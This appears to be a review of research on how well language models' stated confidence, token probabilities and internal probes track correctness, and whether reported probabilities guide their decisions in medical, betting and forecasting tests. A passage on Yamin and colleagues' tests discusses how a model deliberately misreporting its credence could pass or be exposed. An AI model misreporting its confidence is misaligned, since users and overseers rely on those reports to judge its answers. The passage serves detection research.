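Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that, for chat models such as GPT-4, a written number was usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probability. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for the written number and 0.078 for the conditional probability. On science exam questions, the two were close, at 0.201 and 0.219, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the written number's ECE to 0.056. Asking the model to reason before answering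 didn't improve calibration.

Because many providers didn't reveal token probabilities, Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability from ten sampled answers. They therefore compared stated confidence with sampled agreement and didn't test token probabilities directly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Miao Xiong and colleagues that found the opposite, with sampled agreement better than stated confidence. It also cites Shiyu Ni and colleagues, who found token probabilities better than stated confidence on less common questions.

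### The same answers under another prompt

Kim and Kang tested how much changing only the measurement can alter such comparisons. They gave four sets of questions to five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 20 combinations of model and question set with at least 734 questions each. The prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", so every reply contained an answer and a stated confidence.

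The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness verdict fixed. They changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token score, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This text was the bare question followed by "Answer:" in one condition and the full prompt that had produced the answer in another. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

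| Measure | Stated confidence | Token score after the bare question | Token score under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than the token score after the bare question, but worse under the original prompt. Moving from the bare question to the original prompt improved the token score relative to stated confidence in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the better measure changed from stated confidence to the token score, and the difference between the two was too large in both conditions to attribute to chance.

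The average ECE of the token score hardly changes because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt. For a model that is right 60% of the time, those averages are 45 points too low and 13 points too high, so the original prompt looks better. For a model that is right 30% of the time, they are 15 points too low and 43 points too high, so the bare question looks better. The results roughly followed this pattern. The token score was better calibrated under the original prompt in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above one half, and in none of those with accuracy below one half. On ECE, too, the better readout switched in eight combinations.

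Asking for a confidence explained little of the change in ranking. When the prompt asked only for a short guess, stated confidence's lead in AUROC had already fallen from 0.153 to −0.019, and the full confidence prompt lowered it only slightly more, to −0.055. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer in a full sentence when the prompt contains only the question, so the one-word answer "Ladoga" has a low probability however confident the model is in it. When Kim and Kang instead used multiple-choice questions and asked for a letter in every condition, the better readout on AUROC never switched.

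Kim and Kang recommend reading the token score, and setting any threshold, under the prompt that the model uses in practice. A threshold of 0.5 tuned on the original prompt would reject most answers if it were applied after bare questions. The shift in scores also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering.

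They also supplied the answers and had the models write only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of the same correct answer changed the confidence by 0.114. A credence shouldn't depend on how the answer is written, so these numbers fit poorly with Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. Stated confidence ranked the models' own answers fairly well across different questions, so it may track how hard a question is more than whether a particular answer is right.

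### African languages and small models

The language of the question can also affect which readout is better calibrated. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared the two readouts in English and 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a professional translation of 500 multiple-choice questions. For seven chat models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the ECE in the African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the probabilities of the option letters. In English, the two were almost equal. The readouts came from separate prompts, so a model sometimes chose different answers, but the gap in ECE remained on questions where it chose the same answer both times. The gap was small on a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

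Token probabilities also ranked answers better. Their AUROC was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 for stated confidence. This matters more than the difference in calibration, because calibration is easier to correct. Grimbly fitted a curve for each model and language to convert reported confidence into observed accuracy. These curves lowered the ECE in the African languages to about 0.05 for token probabilities and 0.04 for stated confidence, which removed token probabilities' advantage in calibration.

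But such a curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help a user decide which ones to trust. A model using token probabilities could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions without making more errors than it does in English. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could answer about half.

Stated confidence can fail more completely in small chat models. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The spread of its probabilities over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on its internal activations reached 0.837.

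Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency", but the comparison is unfair because this measure counts how many of ten sampled answers are correct, which requires the answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times would have perfect agreement but a count of zero, and a user without the key would see only the agreement.

### Training models to vary the number

Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on that count, from 5% when none of the ten answers was correct to 95% when all were. His preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers. This left almost no examples with low confidence. After training, the model still stated high confidence for nearly every question, its AUROC fell to 0.509, and it answered fewer questions correctly.

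When he put the other questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidences, shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the link between the numbers and the questions. But the trained model wrote almost nothing except "5%" and "95%". It was right on 22% of the answers it gave 5% and 77% of those it gave 95%, so the two numbers are better read as labels for "doubtful" and "likely" than as probabilities. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This second experiment was not part of the registered plan and needs repeating.

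Larger reasoning models also rarely state low confidence to begin with. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three of them stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems. Training one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that included a Brier penalty lowered its calibration error but didn't improve how well its confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. On a hard set of problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

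Reward training learns only from the numbers a model writes, so it reinforces the right number weakly if the model rarely writes it. Suppose the right confidence for an answer is 40%, but the model writes "40%" once in 100 tries and "95%" the other 99 times. The push towards "40%" is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 if the model wrote each number half the time, so it is about 25 times weaker.

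The paper's remedy is a stage of supervised training before the reward training. For each question, the model writes 50 answers. The target confidence for an answer is the average of the share of the 50 that are right and a score of 1 if that answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones, so the average target across all 50 is still 0.6. The training set contains the same number of answers for each target value, and the model doesn't learn to imitate the reasoning in wrong answers. Adding this stage improved calibration and ranking for all five reward methods in the study, with similar accuracy.

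### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Cacioli's probe suggests that a network can distinguish hard questions from easy ones internally even when the model always states "95%". Miao and Ungar (2026) studied this in more detail in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each question to see how often a model was right. Then they trained a linear probe to predict that share from the network's internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. They trained another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence in the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

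Each probe's prediction rises fastest along one direction in the space of internal values. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and directions at right angles can still give correlated readings. So Miao and Ungar found ten directions for each quantity and removed one set at a time. Without the accuracy directions, a probe could still predict stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before, which suggests that information about accuracy and information about stated confidence are largely separate in this model.

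The results were less tidy when the directions were found by subtracting the average internal values of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and doing the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions was up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

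They also tested whether the confidence direction controls what the model writes. Adding multiples of such a direction to the internal values moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set how much of the direction to add for each question, so that the model would state roughly what the probe predicted. The table shows the ECE on mathematics problems.

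| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to report information it has. The evidence supports the more limited claim that the network's internal values contain information about its likely accuracy, and that the written number makes little use of it. A stated "95%" can therefore be wrong about the model's chance of being correct even when better information is available inside the network. But the improvement came from steering the model with a probe that the researchers had trained with an answer key, and a user with that probe could read its estimate directly instead.

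It is also unclear whether the accuracy information counts as a credence. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires that the model use this information, but Miao and Ungar altered the confidence direction, not the accuracy direction, so their experiment doesn't show whether it does. The probe may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this problem in models they had trained to predict their own success. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least part of the information was specific to the model.

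### Written probabilities in forecasting tournaments

Written numbers have a much better record in forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for future events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. Metaculus also enters its own bots. On yes-or-no questions, it gives them a news summary, asks for one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and requires a final line with a probability from 0 to 100%. Metaculus bases the scores on the strictly proper log score.

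In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it has since shrunk to 0.26 points, too little to tell the teams apart. On a yes-or-no question, a team that leads by 20 points gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, and a team that leads by 0.26 points gave it about 0.3% more. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found several systems statistically indistinguishable from elite human forecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so that comparison relies on extrapolation.

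These results support Wagner and Abend's advice to have the model write out the probability of an event. This task also differs from having the model rate its own quiz answer, because the question is about an event, the prompt makes the model consider both outcomes, and developers can keep improving a system by checking its scores on past questions.

But the scores measure whole systems, not single models. The bot that won in spring 2026 searched several news sources, called several models and combined repeated runs. The bot team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. In spring, the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Adding weak bots makes the result worse, and in summer the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points. A good tournament score is strong evidence that the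 printed probability is a good estimate of how likely the event is, but it doesn't show that any model in the system holds that credence or would act on it.

### Which readout to use

Whichever readout a user picks, they need to test it on questions with known answers, using the same prompt and language as in actual use.

| Model and purpose | Readout | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, multiple-choice questions | Probabilities of the option letters | The prompt should list the options and include a few solved examples |
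| Base model, short free-text answers | Sampled agreement, with answers grouped by meaning | Agreement is often too low if the model reasons first |
| Chat model with visible probabilities, deciding which of its answers to trust | Token probability under the prompt that produced the answer | A threshold set under another prompt won't carry over |
| Chat model that returns only text | Stated confidence with several candidate answers, or sampled agreement | Stated numbers may hardly differ between right and wrong answers |
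| Small chat model | Token probabilities, or a probe if the internal values are accessible | Stated confidence may be almost constant |
| Model that reasons at length | Sampled agreement on final answers, or a stated number trained with a proper reward | The token probability of the final answer mostly reflects the reasoning before it |
| Any model, checking an answer from elsewhere | Probability of "True" | Calibration should use answers from the same source |
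| Chat model in a language with little training text | Probabilities of the option letters | Ranking may be too weak to rely on, even after recalibration |
| System that forecasts events | Written probability, as the median of several strong forecasts | The track record belongs to the whole system |

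## Testing whether a reported probability guides the model's choices

A credence is supposed to show in what an agent does, but an observer can infer a model's credence from its choices alone only if the observer knows what the prizes are worth to the model. Without that knowledge, the observer can't conclude that the model that wrote "85%" for Ladoga but declined the bet has a credence below 60%.

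### Why choices alone don't fix a credence

Suppose a farmer will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a drought this summer. If a dollar is worth the same to her with or without a drought, her credence in a drought is 0.6. But a drought would ruin her crops, and a dollar might then be worth twice as much to her. At a price of 60 cents, she gains 40 cents in a drought and loses 60 cents otherwise, so she breaks even when

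p × 2 × 0.40 = (1 − p) × 0.60

This gives a credence of about 0.43. If a dollar were worth half as much to her in a drought, the same price would imply a credence of 0.75.

Watching her make more bets doesn't help. The expected utility of an action a is

p · u(a, 1) + (1 − p) · u(a, 0)

where u(a, 1) is the value of the result if the event happens and u(a, 0) is its value if it doesn't. An observer who prefers to credit the farmer with some other credence r can multiply every u(a, 1) by p/r and every u(a, 0) by (1 − p)/(1 − r). All the expected utilities stay the same, and so do all her choices.

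Economists call utilities like hers state-dependent. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that Ramsey and de Finetti's betting definition of probability assumes that money has a fixed utility. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a unique probability from a person's preferences, but it also assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs. Robert Aumann raised this assumption with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, drop the assumption from Savage's framework and find that preferences no longer determine a unique probability.

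Even if we assume that money has a constant value, the credence we infer from a person's bets depends on which currency we choose. Suppose the dollar will end the year at either 100 or 200 yen, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value, the trader's credence in a rate of 100 is 1/2. If yen have a constant value instead, the second prize is worth twice as much as the first, so the credence is 2/3.

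Nobody knows how much a point is worth to a language model, either when Ladoga is larger or when it isn't. The model could have a credence of 0.85 and still refuse over Ladoga if points are worth less than about a quarter as much to it when Ladoga is larger as when it isn't. That would be a strange preference, but the refusal doesn't rule it out.

### Two tests that allow any utility

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start instead from the model's reported probability and ask whether any roughly rational agent with that credence could act as the model does. Their tests make it possible to check Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition with only the model's outputs and the true outcomes.

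The imagined agent may value outcomes in any way, including the way the farmer does. It needn't choose the best action every time. Its choice probabilities maximize expected utility minus a penalty, which can be any strictly convex function of those probabilities. One such penalty produces a softmax over expected utilities, and another is the one engineers use in reward training to keep a model close to its base version. The main restriction is that utility can depend on the action and the outcome but not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behavior would count as rational, because one could say the agent likes whatever it does in each case.

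A model passes the **sufficiency** test if its action gives an observer who already knows its report no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have it, and diagnoses it in 40 of the 100. If 20 of those 40 are ill but only 10 of the other 60 are, the model fails, because its diagnoses separate sick patients from healthy ones better than its reports do. An agent whose credence was 30% for every patient would have had no basis for separating them. The reports don't have to be calibrated, so if half of the diagnosed patients and half of the others were ill, the model would pass even though 30% would be much too low. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent would pass even if it had the distorted attitudes to risk that psychologists find in people, so risk aversion can't explain a failure.

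**Monotonicity.** As the reported probability rises, choices should shift in one direction. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, but its choices don't shift with its reports. With two actions, the share of one must rise with the report. With three, the share of a middle option such as "defer" can rise and then fall, so Yamin and colleagues score each action by how much more valuable it is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well, dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0). The average score must then rise with the report.

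A short proof shows why. Let q be the agent's choice probabilities at a credence of p, and q′ those at a higher credence of p′. At p the agent does at least as well with q as with q′, and at p′ at least as well with q′ as with q. When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel, which leaves

(p′ − p) · Σ (q′ₐ − qₐ) dₐ ≥ 0

Since p′ is above p, the average score can't fall. The experimenter doesn't know the scores, so a computer searches for any set that works. For example, suppose the shares of "healthy", "defer" and "ill" are 90%, 10% and 0% at low reports, 30%, 50% and 20% at middling ones, and 5%, 25% and 70% at high ones. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give averages of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.825. These choices pass because the averages rise with the reports.

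### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two probability models of fever and crying in children that a pediatrics expert had built. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Each language model gave a probability in one conversation. In another, it read the same case, said whether it could make a decision, and chose a diagnosis as if it had to. The researchers counted the reply as "ill", "healthy" or "defer".

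All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained one program to predict the illness from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks. It also shows how much a model's reports varied when the researchers repeated the question, and how much they changed when the prompt said they would be scored by squared error.

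| Model | Error reduction from knowing the action | Tasks with a clear pass on monotonicity | Spread of repeated reports | Shift under the announced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Results on individual tasks differed widely from the averages. On heart disease, the action reduced the error by 10% even for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. On diabetes, it made almost no difference except for Llama. That isn't necessarily a good result for the other models, because a model's choices provide no information if they are nearly the same for every patient. Diabetes was also the task on which no model clearly passed the monotonicity test.

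Across all tasks, 9 of the 16 combinations clearly passed that test. Six more were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but sometimes didn't move at all. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. A credence about a patient shouldn't depend on how someone will grade it. Announcing the score affected Llama's reports most, and it changed the other three models' reports no more than asking again did.

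Yamin and colleagues conclude from the sufficiency test that the models' actions contain information that their reports leave out. But chance variation in the reports could produce the same result. Suppose a model's underlying credence is 0.3 for some patients and 0.5 for others, and it sometimes reports 0.4 for patients in both groups. Among the patients with a report of 0.4, it will diagnose the illness more often in those from the 0.5 group. The diagnosis then helps to predict the illness, even though the model withheld nothing. Repeated reports have a spread of about 0.1, which is large enough to make such mix-ups common. The failures therefore show that a single report doesn't fully summarize what drives the model's choices, but they don't show why.

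### What a pass proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient, provided the cost is required only to be convex, not strictly convex. If reports and actions meet both conditions, some roughly rational agent that holds the reports as its credences would produce exactly the same data. A stricter test would therefore require further assumptions about utility or an examination of the model's internals. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute the report than to a proof that the model holds it as a credence.

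The tests also don't determine the numerical scale of the reports. Suppose a model always reported half its credence. Patients to whom it assigned the same credence would still get the same report, and a higher credence would still mean a higher report, so the model would pass both tests even though its numbers were all too low. Even a model that always reported 1 minus its credence would pass, because the monotonicity test allows any utility, including one that favors diagnosing healthy people. Under that utility, the reversed reports fit the model's choices.

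A deceiver who misreports by a consistent rule would pass for the same reason, and Yamin and colleagues say their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting. But the tests can expose a deceiver who hides differences between cases. If a model writes "10%" both for patients it considers safe and for patients it considers likely to be ill, then treats the two groups differently, its actions carry information missing from its reports.

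An experimenter can close part of this gap by telling the model at what probability to act. If the model is told to screen every patient whose risk is at least 10%, but it reports half its actual credence, it would start screening at a reported 5%, and the experimenter would see the mismatch. A deceptive model could avoid the mismatch by applying the instruction to its false number, but it would then have to act on that number.

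### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave instructions of this kind in their experiments on inferred belief. They treated every answer, including a written probability, as a noisy sign of one hidden number z between 0 and 1. Nine models answered questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which a given player might secretly be a werewolf, and social-science experiments in which one of two conditions had the higher average result.

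Three of the 16 prompts for each case asked for a probability, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one as a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve covered four probability thresholds for acting, each framed in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, one prompt stated the threshold directly, one stated that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one, and one offered a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1. An agent that cared only about expected points or costs would act in all three once its credence passed 10%.

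For each decision prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log-odds of acting = α + β · ln(z / (1 − z))

where α and β are the same for all cases and β is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. With α = 2.2 and β = 2, for example, the model acts half the time when z is 0.25 and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. The written probability must equal z on average, which gives z its scale.

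The researchers fitted these curves on some cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, which for yes-or-no answers is the AUROC. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, curves fitted on two of the three framings also predicted choices in the third, and the same was true of the three domains.

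A user rarely has 16 answers. In the best models, the single written probability carried over 90% of the above-chance concordance that all the other answers provided together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.92, the written number alone would give about 0.88. In weak models it was a much poorer substitute. They were still more likely to act as z rose, but the value of z at which they acted was often far from the threshold in the prompt and differed between framings that should have been equivalent. A user could therefore use such a model's reports to rank cases, but not to predict the value of z at which it would act.

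Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the true outcome beyond z. For capable models, the average relative violation was below 5%. This fits the idea that noise in single reports caused much of the failure Yamin and colleagues found. The support is weak because the models and tasks differ, and because Smolin and Wilder inferred z partly from the same decisions they then tested.

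A credit-scoring formula with a cut-off would also do well on these measures, since one number determines everything it does. For an interpretationist, that is an objection only if some simpler description predicts the model's behavior equally well. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also test only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, a small part of what people use language models for.

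### The model's belief or the single run's

All 16 prompts told the model to reason before answering, and its reasoning varies between samples. A credence formed during this reasoning might belong to that run (the model plus the text in its context so far) rather than to the model itself, whose parameters are the same in every conversation.

To separate variation in the reasoning from variation in the answers that follow it, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and then drew five probabilities from each. About half of the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages for the five pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of about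 0.07, and so do the answers that follow the same piece of reasoning.

The reasoning also affected decisions. Smolin and Wilder predicted a run's choices from its probability answers, and its probability answers from its choices. They then repeated this using answers from other runs, where the reasoning about the same case was different. Predictions were generally better when the choices and probability answers came from the same run, sometimes by a wide margin, but answers from another run still had some predictive value. The evidence therefore supports attributing some beliefs to the model and more specific ones, shaped by the reasoning in a run, to that run. Some philosophers have proposed attributing beliefs to the character that the model is playing, which this experiment doesn't test.

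Because of this distinction, the share of sampled answers that agree may not match the model's credence in any single run. If the model answers yes for Ladoga in seven of ten runs, it might have been nearly certain of yes in those seven and nearly certain of no in the other three. In that case, 0.7 describes only its tendency across runs.

If each run forms its own credence, that also affects the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues took the report from one conversation and the decision from another, so that the report couldn't influence the decision. The decision would then reflect the second run's view of the patient and carry information that the first run's report doesn't, even if the model is honest in both runs. Someone who wants to explain a particular decision can avoid this by copying the conversation up to just before the decision and asking for the probability in the copy. The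 average over several fresh runs is better for predicting what the model will do in new conversations.

A model can also update its credence less accurately as a run gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' beliefs changed during games with how Bayes' theorem required them to change, given what the models had observed. In early rounds, beliefs decoded from the models' internal values followed the theorem much more closely than beliefs the models wrote out, but the updating deteriorated over long interactions. A probability taken at the start of a long task may therefore be a poor guide to the credence behind a choice near the end.

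### Bets, searches and challenges that disagree with confidence

Older models appeared to do worse. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their behavior in three situations.

In the first, the models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus. An agent that wants to maximize expected money should stake everything on the side that the market underprices. One with logarithmic utility should stake (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on "yes" when its credence p is above the market price m, so it should stake 40% if its credence is 0.7 and the price is 0.5. Most models could do this for a fair coin. But on the real questions, each model bet on the side favored by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their confidence in a majority of cases. With logarithmic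 utility, most models' stakes were further from the right ones than stakes of zero would have been.

The models saw the market price when they bet, but not when they gave their confidence. A model that sensibly moved from 0.7 towards a price of 0.5 should bet less, so this could explain many of the wrong stakes. It wouldn't explain bets on the wrong side, because a model that moved to 0.6 should still bet "yes". A worked example in the prompt might explain those. In the prompt that Pal and colleagues print, the example takes the question's own market price, assumes a credence ten points higher, and recommends a bet on "yes". The coin prompt had an example for each side. A model that copied the "yes" example would ignore its own confidence and bet on the same side under both utilities, as the models did about 90% of the time. The prompt also required a bet even from a model that agreed with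 the market.

The other two situations don't have this problem. In one, the models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. They scored consistency from −1 to 1, where 1 means higher confidence always went with less searching or fewer changed answers. Scores for searching were mostly positive but moderate, and close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities. When confidence was measured by the probability of "True", GPT-4o scored 0.84 on the user challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

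Models' calibration was only weakly related to their consistency, with an average rank correlation of 0.17 across the experiments. With seven models that figure is rough, but it fits the logic of the sufficiency test, which a badly calibrated model can pass. Pal and colleagues also compare readouts, with average consistency scores of 0.61 for sampled agreement, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. These averages aren't comparable, because they used sampled agreement only for challenges and only with open models, and used stated confidence only for bets and searches.

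Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The readouts may miss the credence that guides the model, or the model may have no stable credence. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second less likely for the strongest current models, whose written probabilities predict their bets well when no market price is shown. Stating a confidence may also make behavior more orderly. When Pal and colleagues had three open models add a confidence to their first answer, the consistency of the models' responses to challenges rose by 0.19, as measured by sampled agreement.

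A reported probability that correlates with a model's actions may still be a poor guide to the facts. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models without step-by-step reasoning answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence tracked that decision more closely than whether the answer was correct.

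### Whether the reports obey the laws of probability

Researchers can also compare a model's reports with one another. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into eight identities like this one. The results were seldom zero, and the errors followed a pattern also found in people. Identities that added as many probabilities as they subtracted came out near zero on average. Those with one more added than subtracted came out too high, and those with two more were further off.

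Zhu and Griffiths suggest that coherent credences may lie behind these incoherent reports. On their account, the model behaves as if it drew N samples from an underlying credence θ and combined them with a prior centered on 0.5. If β is the strength of that prior, the average report is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying credences are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for A or B. The first two add up to the third, as the identity requires, but the reports are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third. In an identity with two probabilities added and two subtracted, the extra 0.1s cancel. The data fit this account but don't establish it, because a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same pattern, as Zhu and Griffiths note.

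The size of such errors also matters. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own odds. For example, someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, and would lose 10 cents either way. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for such bets in GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 related questions about stocks, on 100 combinations of stock and day. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2 cents per dollar staked, and it reached one cent in only six of the 100 combinations. The forecasts were incoherent by more than rounding can explain, but the error would be negligible for most purposes.

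Coherence also depends on whether the answers come from the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from separate conversations often failed to add up to 1 or changed when the same event was described differently, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Each conversation may have its own coherent set of credences, or a model that has already written "70%" for yes may just be subtracting that number from 100 to get the probability for no.

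Other tests examine how credences change with evidence. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, larger and more capable base models follow Bayes' theorem more closely. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions with different texts attached. Its average stated confidence was 0.93 with no text, 0.99 with a helpful text and 0.86 with an irrelevant one, such as a text about flat tires for a question about cells. Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change a credence, but here it also changed some of the answers, and the model was reporting its confidence in whatever answer it gave. The drop therefore reflects both changes in confidence and changes in which answer the model was rating.

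### Why coherence and guidance come apart

A model can fail tests of coherence and still act on its reports. For example, reports equal to 0.8θ + 0.1 break the identity above, but they rise whenever θ rises, so each report corresponds to only one value of θ. Without noise, they would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. A model that screens patients when θ is above 0.25 will screen them when its report is above 0.30.

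Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily report probabilities that were consistent with each other. They asked each model for a patient's risk, for the probability of some further finding, and for the risk with and without that finding. If a model gives the finding a probability of 50%, and puts the risk at 40% with it and 10% without it, the overall risk must be 25%. The models' direct answers were typically much further from the risk calculated this way than those of a program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently best.

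Enforcing coherence can make the numbers less accurate. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. Some gave nearly the result that Bayes' theorem requires given the model's own probabilities. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often performed better on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately. In the earlier tumor example, the correct probability after seeing a dark spot is 0.77. A model that overrated the spot, believing it appeared in 95% of scans with tumors and 5% of healthy ones, would calculate 0.89. If it answered "0.75" when asked directly, it would be incoherent but much closer to the correct probability, and a user would have to observe its decisions to learn which of the two numbers it acts on.

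Conversely, a model can report coherent probabilities that play no part in its choices. Suppose an engineer connects a medical model to a published risk table, so that it prints the table's figure whenever someone asks for a probability, but the model still decides whom to screen from its own reading of the patient's notes. The figures come from one consistent set of patient records, so they add up correctly and agree with one another. They would pass every test of coherence, but the sufficiency test would detect the problem once the notes contained useful information that the table left out.

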